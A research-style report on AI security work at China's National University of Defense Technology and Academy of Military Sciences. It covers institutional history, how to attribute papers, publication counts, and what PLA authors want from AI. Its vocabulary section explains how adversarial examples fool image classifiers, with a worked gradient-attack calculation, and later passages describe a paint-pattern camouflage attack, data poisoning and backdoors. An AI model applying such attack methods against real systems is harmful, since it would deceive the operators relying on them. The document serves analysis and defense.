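# AI security research inside the Chinese military: the National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Sciences

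## The two institutions and what they mean by AI security

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, runs its own universities and research institutes. Researchers at two of them publish openly on how AI systems fail, how an opponent can deceive them and how to test them before use. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is a military university in Changsha, Hunan province. The Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), based in Beijing, is the PLA's highest-level research institute. Both answer to the Central Military Commission, the body chaired by Xi Jinping that commands the Chinese armed forces.

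NUDT does research and also educates officers and engineers up to the doctorate, while AMS exists to do research. AMS staff write military theory, which concerns how to organize forces and fight with them, and since 2017 they have worked in the same organization as many scientists and engineers. The two institutions' roles overlap, since AMS also has graduate students and NUDT also advises the leadership on strategy. The difference still matters when reading a paper on attacks against AI, because a chapter of a student's thesis and the product of a defense laboratory can look much the same in print.

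### From Harbin and Beijing to the reforms of 2017

The National University of Defense Technology, the older of the two institutions, began in Harbin in 1953 as the PLA's Military Academy of Engineering. It moved to Changsha in 1970 and took its present name in 1978, according to its English-language chronology. It is best known for the Tianhe supercomputers and its contributions to the BeiDou satellite navigation system, both of which appear in *At A Glance*, the university's description of itself from about 2024.

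In 2015 the US Department of Commerce added NUDT to its Entity List, which means US companies need a license to export controlled goods, software and technology to the university. The listing does not stop anyone from reading or citing NUDT researchers' publications.

AMS was founded in March 1958. In 2002 it had about 500 researchers, who mostly wrote reports for the military leadership, ghostwritten speeches, drafts of the defense white papers, and studies of foreign armed forces and future war.

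The 2017 reforms changed both institutions. The PLA cut its academic institutions from 67 to 37, largely by merging them, and rebuilt NUDT out of six: the old NUDT, the University of International Relations, the National Defense Information Institute, the Xi'an Communication Institute, the College of Electronic Engineering, and another PLA university's College of Meteorology and Oceanography. It also gave NUDT the Sixty-Third Research Institute, whose supervisors today work on protecting radio links from jamming and managing the electromagnetic spectrum. The rebuilt university had eleven colleges. The College of Intelligence Science and Technology and the College of Systems Engineering are directly relevant to AI, and the colleges for computing and for electronic science also do much relevant work.

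In July 2017 Xi told the rebuilt university in a message to keep up with world trends in military technology and to meet the demands of winning "informatized" local wars, meaning wars fought with networked sensors and weapons. The same month, the Central Military Commission made Lieutenant General Yang Xuejun, an engineer and former president of NUDT, president of AMS. The appointment fitted a reform that *China’s “New” Academy of Military Science*, an article in China Brief from the Jamestown Foundation, a US research organization, describes as an effort to blend the academy's traditional work on doctrine with capabilities from the science and technology community.

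AMS took in six institutes through a merger. CCAS, an Indian website whose account closely resembles the Jamestown article, lists them as military medicine, systems engineering, defense science and technology innovation, military law, chemical defense and defense engineering. According to the same account, they had belonged to the PLA's general departments, the large staff organizations that the reforms abolished. AMS kept its older theory departments but consolidated them.

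The institute for defense science and technology innovation, or Defense Innovation Institute for short, is the most important one for AI. Its English name varies from paper to paper. It houses an Artificial Intelligence Research Center. *Artificial Intelligence Technology and China's Defense System*, an article on the website of the US Air Force's Air University, credits the Ministry of National Defense with creating both an Artificial Intelligence Research Centre and an Unmanned Systems Research Centre. This is probably imprecise, since the ministry is mainly the PLA's public face. AMS researchers' bylines are better evidence, and they place the AI center inside the Defense Innovation Institute. The unmanned systems center probably belongs to the same institute, but the article does not establish that.

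Xi inspected the reorganized academy on May 16, 2018, and told its staff that research there should be "combat-oriented", according to Xinhua's *Xi demands high-level research institutions for strong military* (2018). Peking University's *军事科学院简介* (2021), a profile of AMS, lists three duties for the academy: developing new military theory, new defense technology, and new ways of organizing military research. It also reports that AMS had 25 members of China's two national academies of science and engineering, six national key laboratories and more than 200 military and provincial ones. That is a very different organization from the AMS of 2002, which had 500 researchers, though the profile reads like publicity and gives no staff total.

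The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) spent 2018 working out what its new mission meant. *“双一流”建设2018年度进展报告* (2019) is its progress report for that year under "Double First-Class", a national program to build world-class universities and disciplines. The university closed or merged 21 disciplines that it judged to have weak ties to military technology, no pressing demand or weak foundations. Its research plan, under the slogan "research for war", kept four established strengths at the center: high-performance computing, aerospace, directed energy, and navigation and positioning. It also planned to build up electronic countermeasures, meteorology and oceanography, communications, and military intelligence, which correspond closely to the schools it had just absorbed. AI is not named in either group, but "intelligence science" is among nine clusters of disciplines that were to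 get better teaching facilities.

In the same report, NUDT also judges itself by patents and citations. It counted 593 patents granted in the year and more than 140 papers that had newly entered the top tenth of their fields in a citation database. It named basic research as one of its weak points. NUDT has to show both military usefulness and academic standing, which gives it two reasons to publish on a fashionable subject, and readers cannot tell from the slogan about war which reason led to a given paper.

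### The structure in 2026

The largest change since then came in 2025, when NUDT lost its College of Information and Communication. On May 15 a defense ministry spokesman announced that the Central Military Commission had decided to set up three new military universities, including one for information support, according to Xinhua's *China to establish 3 new military academies* (2025). The PLA Information Support Force Engineering University opened in Wuhan on June 28. Global Times' *State media visits campuses as China's three new military academies* (2025) reports that it combines the NUDT college with a school of the Army Engineering University. English-language reports call the second school a "communication institute," but in Chinese it is called a school for communications non-commissioned officers. The new university planned to admit 401 undergraduates from 15 provinces in its first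 year, according to *China Military Digest* (2025), a monthly bulletin from IDSA, an Indian defense research institute.

The new university is the only one directly under the Information Support Force, and its ten undergraduate majors include information security, data science and "intelligent vision engineering", according to Huanqiu's *带你揭开这3所新调整组建军队院校的神秘面纱*, a Chinese profile of the three new schools. The force dates from 2024 and appears to have grown out of the PLA base responsible for communications networks and their defense; the Central Military Commission commands it directly, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research body of the US Air Force. The transfer reversed part of the 2017 merger that had brought communications schools into NUDT. It also means that a paper from the old college counts as NUDT work, though the researchers who wrote it may now publish under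 another institution's name.

The latest detailed account of what remains is the National University of Defense Technology's prospectus for doctoral applicants, *2026年博士研究生招生简章* (October 2025). It lists eleven units that admit graduate students. The list no longer includes the College of Information and Communication, and it includes a college for basic military and political education. Most of the units are in Changsha, but the foreign languages college is in Nanjing and the electronic countermeasures college is in Hefei.

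NUDT's prospectus lists more than 7,000 teaching and research staff, over 660 doctoral supervisors and 14 national key laboratories. Its English website lists "4000+" faculty, 600 supervisors and three state key laboratories. The categories probably differ, and part of the gap may be because the figures were compiled at different times. The discrepancy makes any estimate of papers per researcher uncertain.

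An author affiliated with NUDT is not necessarily in the military, because the university also trains civilian doctoral students. It planned to admit 764 of them for 2026, many in fields where one would expect to find AI research. These include 99 places in computer science, 106 in information and communication engineering at the College of Electronic Science, and 47 in control science at the College of Intelligence Science. NUDT publishes its quota for military doctoral students only on the PLA's internal network.

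Three disciplines have no civilian places: military command, political work in the armed forces, and 军事智能. 军事智能 means "military AI" rather than "military intelligence", because 智能 is intelligence in the sense of "artificial intelligence", while intelligence about an enemy is 情报. The colleges of computing, electronic science, intelligence science and systems engineering all offer 军事智能. Its students in the computing college work on battlefield awareness, and those in the electronic science college work on "intelligent perception and information warfare". NUDT admits only serving military personnel and the PLA's own civilian employees to the discipline, and the computing college takes only military students. This is some evidence that the university keeps its most openly military AI work apart from the rest, although the same professors often supervise both. Liu Li and Gao Xunzhang, for example,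 take students in information warfare and in ordinary information engineering.

Work on testing and reliability has a place in the prospectus as well. In the College of Intelligence Science, Tao Junyong supervises research on the test and evaluation of unmanned intelligent systems, and several supervisors in the computing college offer "high-trust software". The admission rules also contain an incentive that has nothing to do with war: a first-author paper from the past five years is one of five ways for an applicant to meet the academic requirement. (Command of a company is another.)

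### The vocabulary

Two military terms, intelligentization and kill chain, come up constantly. Intelligentization is the PLA's word for modernizing its forces with AI, which would hand machines part of the perceiving, planning and deciding. It follows mechanization and then informatization, the stage that connected sensors, weapons and headquarters. Chinese writers discuss the technical obstacles at length, and *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examines their views. A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. A model that recognizes targets works near the beginning of the chain, so its mistakes can affect every later step.

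The Chinese word translated as "security" in "AI security", *anquan* (安全), covers both safety, which usually means freedom from accidents and malfunctions, and security, which means protection against somebody who intends harm. NUDT's list of research topics includes both senses. In 网络空间安全, "cyberspace security", the danger is an attacker. A specialist in electromagnetic suspension supervises 智能系统安全控制, which is sensibly translated as something like "safe control of intelligent systems", and there the danger is more likely a machine that goes wrong by itself. One research team at the aerospace college has *anquan* in its name, but it is unclear which sense is meant. "AI security" is therefore best read broadly, as protection of AI systems against attack and failure. A reader can tell which of the two a paper is about by checking whether its experiments include an opponent.

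A phone app that names the object in a photograph, such as a bus, uses an image classifier. This model turns the pixel values into a score for each of its categories and returns the category with the highest score. Robustness is how well the classifier keeps giving correct answers when something disturbs its input. The disturbance may be accidental, such as rain on the lens, or deliberate.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In the standard version, the attacker starts with a picture *x* whose correct label is *y* and looks for a change δ that makes the classifier give *x* + δ a label other than *y*. No pixel value may change by more than a small amount ε. If ε is 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, most people would have trouble telling the two pictures apart, but the classifier may give the altered one a wrong label, such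 as "ostrich".

Small changes to an image can fool a model because their effects add up across many pixels. In a simplified model, the score for "bus" is a weighted sum of the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.001 or -0.001. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Random noise that moves each value up or down by 0.03 typically changes the score by about 0.01, because the effects mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can move every value by the same amount in the direction that lowers the score, which then falls by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.03, or about 4.5, nearly 400 times as much. Real neural networks are not simple sums, but attackers exploit much the same effect by calculating the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input increases the model's error fastest. A good result under noise, blur or fog is therefore poor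 evidence that a model resists attack.

The attacker in this calculation knew the model's weights, which makes it a white-box attack, one with access to the model's inner workings. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such access and must either send the model many inputs and learn from its answers, or build an attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. An enemy will seldom have the weights of a military system, so black-box results are usually closer to field conditions, but white-box attacks are a harder test of a defense. In a physical attack, the attacker changes the real object, for instance by painting a pattern on the bus. This adds another difficulty because the pattern has to work from different distances and angles and in different light.

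Classifiers for synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images can fail in the same ways as classifiers for ordinary photographs. SAR forms images from a moving platform, by day or night and through cloud. The changes that count as small or feasible are different for SAR images than for photographs, because an attacker cannot alter a radar echo simply by repainting an object.

Trustworthiness is the broadest of the terms, covering reliability, robustness, explainability, predictability and controllability. For a classifier, these would mean roughly that it works day after day, withstands disturbance, gives users some grounds for its answers, behaves as they expect in new conditions, and lets them correct it or switch it off. A classifier can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a claim to improve "trustworthiness" is fairly uninformative unless the paper specifies which property was measured.

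The military uses test and evaluation, meaning trials and measurements, to decide whether a system is fit for use. For the bus classifier, testers might record its accuracy on clean pictures, then in bad weather, then under a set of known attacks. Such trials can find failures but cannot show that none remain, since an attack that nobody tried may still succeed. Formal verification aims for that stronger result by proving mathematically that a model meets a stated property for every input in a given range. For example, it could prove that no change within ε will make the model label this picture of a bus as anything else. The proof holds only for that picture and that ε, so it does not extend to a bus under a camouflage net.

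## How to tell which military unit wrote a paper, and how much is published

Attribution starts with the byline, which is enough to identify the institution for many papers from NUDT or AMS. The next steps, which take progressively longer, are to match the institution's name against its known variants, check the e-mail domains, read the funding line, look up the authors' other papers, and search Chinese-language journals. These steps help to work out which part of the institution did the research and how the authors know each other.

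### Working through a title page

*FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) presents a paint pattern that hides a car from object-detection software. The title page lists eight authors, with a small number after each name that links it to an institution. The first author, Donghua Wang, is at Zhejiang University, a civilian university. The other seven are at the "Defense Innovation Institute, Chinese Academy of Military Science", and one of them is the corresponding author, usually a senior member of the group. A database that records only the first author's affiliation would list this paper under Zhejiang University and miss AMS.

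The next step is to match the units' English names, which vary between papers. "Chinese Academy of Military Science" is AMS, but it is easy to confuse with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a civilian organization. The Defense Innovation Institute also appears as the "National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology", which is easy to mistake for NUDT. The Chinese names vary less, so it helps to check them when a journal prints both.

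The China Aerospace Studies Institute, or CASI, has a free spreadsheet of about 200 organizations in or near China's defense research system, with their English names, Chinese names and aliases. It has no entry for the Defense Innovation Institute. These are some of the names a reader of AI papers is likely to need:

| Unit | Chinese name | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| NUDT | 国防科技大学 | 国防科学技术大学 (its longer name before 2017); Changsha Institute of Technology (its name in the 1970s) |
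| AMS | 军事科学院 | Academy of Military Science; Chinese Academy of Military Science |
| Defense Innovation Institute, AMS | 国防科技创新研究院 | National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology |
| Institute of Systems Engineering, AMS | 系统工程研究院 | Beijing Institute of Systems Engineering |
| Target recognition laboratory, NUDT | 精确制导自动目标识别国防科技重点实验室 | National Key Laboratory of Automatic Target Recognition; ATR Key Laboratory |
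| Parallel computing laboratory, NUDT | 并行与分布处理国防科技重点实验室 | Science and Technology on Parallel and Distributed Processing Laboratory |

CASI notes that laboratories of this type often drop the word "Defense" from their names. The target recognition laboratory usually drops "precision guidance" as well, which removes the clearest clue to its purpose. A matching laboratory name is still only a lead, because CASI lists Shenzhen University as well as NUDT under that laboratory, so the name alone does not show that an author works at NUDT. The spreadsheet also has mistakes. One alias it gives for NUDT, 过反复可达, is nonsense in Chinese and looks like a typing slip for 国防科大, the university's usual abbreviation.

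*FCA* lists seven authors from the institute. Three use e-mail addresses at nudt.edu.cn, three use commercial services and one uses a Peking University address. The NUDT addresses suggest overlapping staff, or researchers who trained at NUDT and kept their addresses when they moved to AMS. They do not show that NUDT and AMS ran a joint program, just as the Peking University address does not show a joint program with that university. A jointly run laboratory in the byline, or authors who list both affiliations, would be better evidence, but *FCA* has neither.

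The funding acknowledgment provides a little more evidence. Wang and colleagues list three grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a civilian funder, and one grant for postgraduate research from Hunan province. They do not specify whose grant the Hunan one was, but NUDT is in Hunan, while AMS and Zhejiang University are not. The most likely explanation is that at least one author was a graduate student at NUDT. They list no military funder, but this is weak evidence of a civilian purpose because a military institute can pay for research through salaries and equipment, without any grant to acknowledge.

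If e-mail addresses don't make clear which unit the authors belong to, their other papers can help. If the three authors with NUDT addresses listed NUDT in earlier papers and AMS in all the later ones, they probably changed jobs. If they listed both in the same years, they may have held two posts. Many Chinese names look identical in the Latin alphabet, so a shared co-author or the name in Chinese characters is a safer way to confirm that two papers have the same author.

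Chinese-language journals come last because they take the most effort to check, but they can give better information. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Cyberspace Defense* (Yu, Yan and Zhou, 2022) appeared in *Acta Automatica Sinica*, whose web page gives each author's post and department in Chinese and English. Yu was a doctoral candidate at NUDT's College of Systems Engineering, and Zhou was an associate professor there and the corresponding author. Yan was a professor at Shenzhen University. The funding came from the national science foundation and from talent programs run by Hunan and Changsha. These details suggest that the paper was part of a student's training, which is hard to tell from a typical English byline.

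Yu's NUDT address on the same page ends in 19, which looks like his year of entry. Two of the three NUDT addresses in *FCA* end in 13 and 09. If those digits are also years of entry, two of the AMS researchers started at NUDT in 2013 and 2009, well before the Defense Innovation Institute existed. That supports the explanation that they trained at NUDT and later worked at AMS.

A search should also cover the military's own journals, where officers discuss what they want from AI. A paper from the US research organization RAND (2026) drew on more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025.

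### The count from 2021

The most detailed count of Chinese military AI papers, *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* (Murdick, Chou and colleagues, 2021), covers only 2010 to 2019. The team, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched CNKI, the largest Chinese database of academic work, and three international databases in October 2020. They counted a paper if at least one author listed an affiliation with the PLA, the Ministry of Public Security (the national police) or the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. They identified the AI papers using Chinese keywords and a machine-learning classifier.

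They found that 51,602 AI papers, 93 percent of the total, were available only in CNKI. The other 3,734 appeared elsewhere, mostly in English. The number of AI papers grew an average of 18 percent a year between 2017 and 2019, while the security forces' output on all subjects fell roughly 3 percent a year.

To see what the papers were about, Murdick and colleagues sorted the world's scientific literature into clusters of papers that tend to cite one another. They then kept the clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers concerned AI. These clusters held 13,093 of the security forces' papers in CNKI:

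| Field | All security forces | PLA "Ground Force/Miscellaneous" |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 5,503 | 2,963 |
| Robotics | 546 | 304 |
| Natural language processing | 383 | 283 |
| General AI and machine learning | 6,661 | 3,190 |
| Total | 13,093 | 6,740 |

Computer vision, which includes target detection and face recognition, was by far the most active subfield, with 42 percent of the papers. The "general" row is larger, but it combines all the papers that fit no other subfield, on topics from path planning to intrusion detection.

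The right-hand column is Murdick and colleagues' closest figure for NUDT and AMS, but it also covers the army, the PLA's equipment department and the Strategic Support Force, which the PLA has since dissolved. NUDT and AMS therefore wrote at most about 6,740 of the papers, and possibly far fewer. The data would support a finer breakdown. For example, NUDT researchers wrote 10 of the 18 papers in one small cluster, on robots that cross rough ground.

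Murdick and colleagues did not try to judge quality, and they relied on authors' self-reported affiliations. The period they studied ended two years before *FCA* appeared, so the study covers little of the work of the Defense Innovation Institute, which was new at the time.

### The search for a newer count

No newer count of AI papers from NUDT or AMS seems to be public. The nearest substitute is from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that tracks the most-cited tenth of papers in dozens of technologies. Its *AUKUS Relevant Technologies* (2023) covers 23 of these technologies, using papers from 2018 to 2022, and ranks NUDT first in the world in two of them, electronic warfare and advanced aircraft engines.

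One of the 23 technologies, "adversarial AI - reverse engineering", is close to AI security. China had the largest share of highly cited papers there, at 30.9 percent, but the University of California system was the leading institution. ASPI's snapshot lists only the top institution in each technology, so it doesn't show where NUDT ranked.

The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* introduces a later edition of the tracker, which covers papers from 2021 to 2025. Its headline figures compare countries, so they don't separate NUDT from hundreds of civilian universities. ASPI also sells access to a tracker of individual Chinese universities, but its free profiles cover only three institutions, and NUDT is not among them.

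*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a newer CSET study, examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. These are invitations to sell something to the military, so they are evidence of demand but don't measure how many papers anyone wrote.

### How counts go wrong

Searching only in English is the biggest source of error. By CSET's figures, an English-only search would have missed 93 percent of the AI papers but far fewer of the topics, since all but one of the 1,690 AI clusters with papers in CNKI also had English papers by security-force authors. CSET's own count of Chinese papers is incomplete too, because it used CNKI's journals but not its separate collections of theses and conference proceedings. The missing theses matter for the National University of Defense Technology, which trains hundreds of doctoral students.

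The amount of work credited to each institution also depends on the counting rule. The CSET rule would count *FCA* as one PLA paper because at least one author is at a PLA institution. ASPI divides each paper equally among its authors, which would give seven eighths of *FCA* to AMS and one eighth to Zhejiang University. A rule that credits only the first author's institution would give AMS nothing. None of these rules would credit NUDT, despite the three NUDT e-mail addresses.

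Some authors hide their employer. *Picking flowers, making honey* (Joske 2018), an ASPI report on PLA scientists abroad, has a chapter on "institutes that don't exist". Defense One (2018) gave two examples from ASPI's research: the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology, which scientists from the PLA's rocket force university claimed as their employer, and the Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute, which CASI lists as an alias of the PLA's Information Engineering University. Neither is a cover for NUDT or AMS, but a count of PLA papers that misses these names will be too low.

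Numbered units are also hard to attribute. "Unit 63820" on a byline refers to the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center. CASI's spreadsheet also lists the center under the name of an AMS test base, but elsewhere places it under the Strategic Support Force. Whether its papers belong in an AMS total depends on which entry is correct, and perhaps on the year. A search by institution will miss papers that give no affiliation, or only the civilian affiliation of an author who also holds a military post.

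Reorganizations and inconsistent translations make comparisons over time unreliable. CASI's spreadsheet lists one former NUDT college, 机电工程与自动化学院, as the "School of Mechanical Engineering", while CSET translated the name as "Electrical Engineering and Automation". Its successor is the College of Intelligence Science. The schools that NUDT absorbed in 2017 had published under their own names, which also vary. For example, MDWiki's *National University of Defense Technology*, a copy of a wiki article, lists a "PLA Xi'an Telecommunication College" that other accounts call the Xi'an Communication Institute. A graph of NUDT papers by year would probably jump after 2017 and dip after the university lost a college in 2025, even if every researcher kept writing at the same rate.

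No search of published papers can find classified work. Murdick and colleagues thought it likely that authors avoid discussing specific military applications in public. They also took the small output of the People's Armed Police as a sign that it publishes a smaller fraction of its research than the police ministry does, but it may just do less research. Similarly, a fall in published papers over time could mean less research or more secrecy.

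Nobody appears to have published a count of AI security papers from NUDT or AMS, and the existing totals for AI papers can't substitute for one. CSET's AI papers include more than 3,000 in medicine, and 12 percent had authors at hospitals or other medical organizations. CSET had no category for attacks on AI models or defenses against them.

A keyword search would not easily fill the gap. The Chinese word for "adversarial" in "adversarial machine learning", 对抗, is also used for "countermeasures" in "electronic countermeasures", so searching NUDT's papers for it would return a lot of work on jamming. In English, "adversarial" also returns papers on generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing synthetic images that often has nothing to do with an attacker. A usable count would need searches in both languages and someone to read the abstracts and decide whether to include, say,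 a radar classifier built to withstand noise but never tested against an opponent. It counts if "AI security" covers accidental failure, and two careful people who disagree about that could arrive at very different totals.

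## What Chinese military authors say they need from AI, and what they leave out

A paper on fooling or defending an image classifier is easier to judge next to a list of what the military says it needs. Two US studies cover much of what Chinese authors have written about those needs. Bresnick, of CSET, read articles from 2020 to 2022, and a team at RAND read articles from January 2024 to July 2025. Both found high hopes for AI and a shortage of data to train it on. They differ on whether Chinese authors worry about losing control of AI or about AI making war more likely, and much of that difference probably comes from which articles each covered.

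### Articles on barriers, 2020 to 2022

Bresnick searched CNKI in March 2023 for articles whose titles or abstracts paired a term for AI with a term for weapons or deterrence. He discarded irrelevant results and read the remaining 130 articles in full. Of these, 59 discuss barriers to developing or fielding military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20, engineers and researchers in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 give no affiliation.

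About a third of the articles Bresnick draws on for the views of "Chinese defense experts" come from the PLA. NUDT is the most common affiliation, with a count of 14. AMS is not among the seven most common, which all have counts of at least four. These are probably counts of authors rather than articles, because the five defense-industry institutes on the list add up to 23, and the industry wrote only 16 of the articles. NUDT may therefore account for only a handful of articles.

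Openly criticizing the PLA can damage a Chinese author's career, so Bresnick treated recommendations as evidence of weaknesses. If an author called for better sensors, he inferred that the author thought the current ones were inadequate. This is a sensible way to read cautious writers, but it probably overstates their discontent, because engineers recommend further work on almost everything. Bresnick does not claim that the authors have any influence inside the PLA or know about its most advanced systems.

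### What they distrust about AI

The authors expected AI to speed up decisions, improve targeting and take soldiers off the battlefield. Their doubts were about the AI of the time, which some of them called "weak", meaning that it could handle specific tasks with clear boundaries but could not reason about anything abstract. Bresnick sorts the doubts into six kinds:

| Concern | Example of the complaint | Articles cited |
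|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Machine learning is a "black box", which makes it hard to trust | 13 |
| Reliability | Unreliable AI weapons could make war between great powers more likely | 5 |
| Predictability | Unpredictable systems will cause more accidents and mistakes | 5 |
| Controllability | People may be unable to control AI completely, which could endanger society | 2 |
| Robustness and security | Adversarial examples can deceive neural networks | 2 |
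| Bias | Image-recognition algorithms are prone to bias | 1 |

The last column gives the number of different articles cited in his endnotes for each concern. He chose these articles as examples, so the numbers are only a rough guide to how often authors raised each concern.

The authors' main worry about explainability was that commanders would not trust recommendations they could not understand. A few applied the point to nuclear weapons, arguing that poorly explainable algorithms would be risky in nuclear command or in early warning of an attack.

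Reliability and predictability come up mostly in articles about autonomous weapons and about strategic stability, meaning that no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first or in racing to build more weapons. Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang (2021), for example, argued in an article on arms control for lethal autonomous weapons that these weapons depend on techniques such as deep learning, which make their behavior harder to explain and predict. Another group of authors worried that bias could produce false alarms, because a false alarm about an enemy attack could lead to a real attack.

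The row on robustness and security is the closest to the technical research on AI security, but only two articles support it. One is by researchers at Tsinghua University, a civilian institution. The other, by Zeng Zilin (2020), is about how the US Army is adopting AI and what others can learn from it, and it is the only one Bresnick cites for the point about adversarial examples. Elsewhere he cites an article on air defense whose authors call specialized attacks on software or hardware the Achilles' heel of AI. In the middle of this period, AMS researchers published *FCA*, an adversarial attack that uses a paint pattern to hide cars. The broader military literature, at least as Bresnick samples it, was paying more attention to whether an officer could understand the machine.

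Both controllability articles in the table are about law. Du Jin (2022) wrote about crimes involving AI weapons, and Zhang Guyue (2021) wrote about how the laws of war should apply to them. In his main text, Bresnick adds an article by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun (2022) in the journal *Foreign Affairs Review*. He cites it for the further warnings that a military could escalate a conflict if it loses control of an AI system, and could escalate one by accident if it relies on AI too heavily. He describes an article in that journal as having PLA-affiliated authors, and it is very probably this one.

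The authors also wanted better standards and testing for military AI.

### Too little data, and data that an enemy can alter

The complaints about data are more concrete, and several are specific to China. Two authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote in a 2020 article on naval gunnery that the navy keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. Others complained that the PLA keeps poor track of its data, so neither its own units nor its suppliers know what exists.

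A bigger problem is that China has little combat data, because it has not fought a war in more than four decades. Li Boxia and three co-authors (2022) found problems with each possible substitute. Exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a model trained on them may behave differently in a real war, and simulations take a lot of time and money. Even real combat data would be hard to use, because it is difficult to label correctly amid the confusion of battle and the enemy's attempts to deceive. Much of what Bresnick reports about combat data comes from this one article.

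Some authors proposed getting more data through better record-keeping, simulation or partnerships with commercial firms. Others wanted methods that need less data, such as adapting a model trained on one problem to a similar one (transfer learning), or combining a small dataset with human knowledge written in a form that a machine can use. To meet the demand for such methods, researchers would have to show that a model can recognize targets from a few examples of each, ideally collected under different conditions from the test data.

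Collecting more data also gives an enemy more to attack. Some authors warned that an adversary could contaminate the training data, causing the model to make mistakes or become unusable. Others pointed out that data gets harder to protect as the amount grows. The PLA-affiliated authors in *Foreign Affairs Review* cited a 2011 cyberattack on US drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada as evidence that even the most advanced militaries are vulnerable. They said network paralysis, tampering with algorithms and the destruction of data are difficult to prevent.

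### Kill chains, 2024 to 2025

The RAND study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), used a different kind of sample. It covered 16 journals, most of them technical, as well as publications by faculty at NUDT's College of Intelligence Science and news media such as *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper.

Their main finding is that the PLA's AI work centers on kill chains. They divide it into four lines of research:

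- using AI in the separate steps of a kill chain, such as detecting, classifying and tracking a target
- combining information from land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum
- getting many unmanned systems to work together, above all swarms of drones
- moving data between all of these quickly and without interruption.

*PLA Daily* carried one or two articles a month on using AI to strengthen kill chains. In one, Gao Kai and Chen Liang (2025), from an air defense brigade, described a way of assigning strikes that resembles a ride-hailing app. Commanders would publish a list of targets without deciding which weapon should hit which. Software would estimate what each available weapon could do to each target, assign the strikes, and close the kill chain autonomously. The scheme depends on an accurate target list, so a model that mistakes a decoy for a missile launcher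 would waste a strike even if the rest of the software worked well.

NUDT authors have written on the third and fourth lines. Pei Shuai, Shi Haiming and Huo Jianglei (2024) expected unmanned systems to match manned ones in number and then increasingly become the "main actors" in war. Zhou Xiaoli (2025) called an intelligent battlefield network the foundation of the kill chain. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that NUDT researchers were testing swarm software on real drones, with one operator controlling more than 200. The reported tests go further than the publications from 2024 and 2025, in which Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of machines collaborating in combat or speeding up decisions, and no evidence that the PLA had put either into practice.

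The evidence from AMS is more limited. Wang and colleagues quote an article by Lu Rui, Wang Liying and Geng Shuai (2025), who predicted that AI would be "ubiquitous across all domains" and bring smarter decisions and precise lethality. Wang and colleagues place the three at an AMS consultation center in one passage and in an army brigade in another.

There are two reasons for caution about the main finding. First, the RAND team started with a few journals and added others as it went, including ones such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Electronic Information Warfare Technology* that were likely to publish articles about weapons. Second, the team argues that the sample is representative because it matches the PLA's stated goal of AI-driven kill chains, which is somewhat circular.

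They also used their own judgment to categorize many papers. For example, they put a paper on improving underwater images under "classify" because it might help the PLA classify underwater threats, though it might also help marine biologists. When a paper's only link to a kill chain is that somebody could use it in one, the link is weak evidence of what its authors intended. CSET's work on PLA procurement is a better guide to what the military wants to buy.

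### Weaknesses that the authors admit

Authors still complained of a shortage of data in 2024 and 2025, both for underwater sensing, where sensors are limited, and for complex air combat. They proposed familiar remedies: collecting more, standardizing measurements, generating synthetic data, or building models that need less data. For the last approach, Wang and colleagues cite papers including one by Shi Songhao and Wang Xiaodan (2024) on recognizing targets in SAR images from small samples. That paper is one of the clearer examples of technical research addressing a problem that military authors raise.

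Authors in the later period said more about what an enemy might do to a model. One fear was backdoors, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model and triggers later. Researchers at the PLA's Army Research Institute published a framework in 2024 for evaluating defenses against them. The evidence is uneven here too, since one of the papers that the RAND team cites on backdoors appears from its title to be about using deep learning to analyze computer users' behavior. Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie (2025), of the PLA's Army Engineering University, warned that an enemy could attack the computing centers or power plants that an AI system needs.

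Deception was another concern. Two authors in 2024 warned that an enemy could use fake signals, maps and videos to mislead the PLA's AI, and predicted that AI would change the fog of war but not clear it. Their warning is much closer to a demand for AI security research than anything in the table above. Research that addressed it would have to include an opponent who knows the PLA is using AI and adapts to it.

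Authors also worried about problems that can arise without any enemy action. One was hallucination, in which a model states something false as though it were true. Another was "information cocoons", in which officers see only the sources and explanations that the AI presents. Some added that AI makes mistakes no human would make, so its users may not think to look for them. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argued that a model cannot take responsibility for an action, so its users have to know its limits and be clear about who is accountable.

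Wang and colleagues also have doubts about automating the whole chain. They think the AI of late 2025 was well suited to finding and classifying targets but too brittle for many tactical decisions. If they are right, the PLA could use AI soonest for target recognition, and attacks on recognition models would also matter soonest.

### The missing subjects

The RAND team found little in PLA publications about four problems that Western specialists often discuss: AI that acts outside human control, escalation, political instability, and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They also found no article specifically about "politically reliable" AI, meaning AI that meets the Communist Party's political and ideological requirements. That is surprising because China's civilian departments have rules on AI-generated content, including penalties for output that defames the PLA.

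Wang and colleagues do not claim to know why. They suggest that PLA researchers may lack interest in the four problems or not appreciate the risks, that the PLA may confine the discussion to classified or internal journals, or that it may leave such questions to civilian experts. They separately suggest that the PLA takes political reliability for granted in any system it uses, and add that somebody still needs to check whether that assumption is valid.

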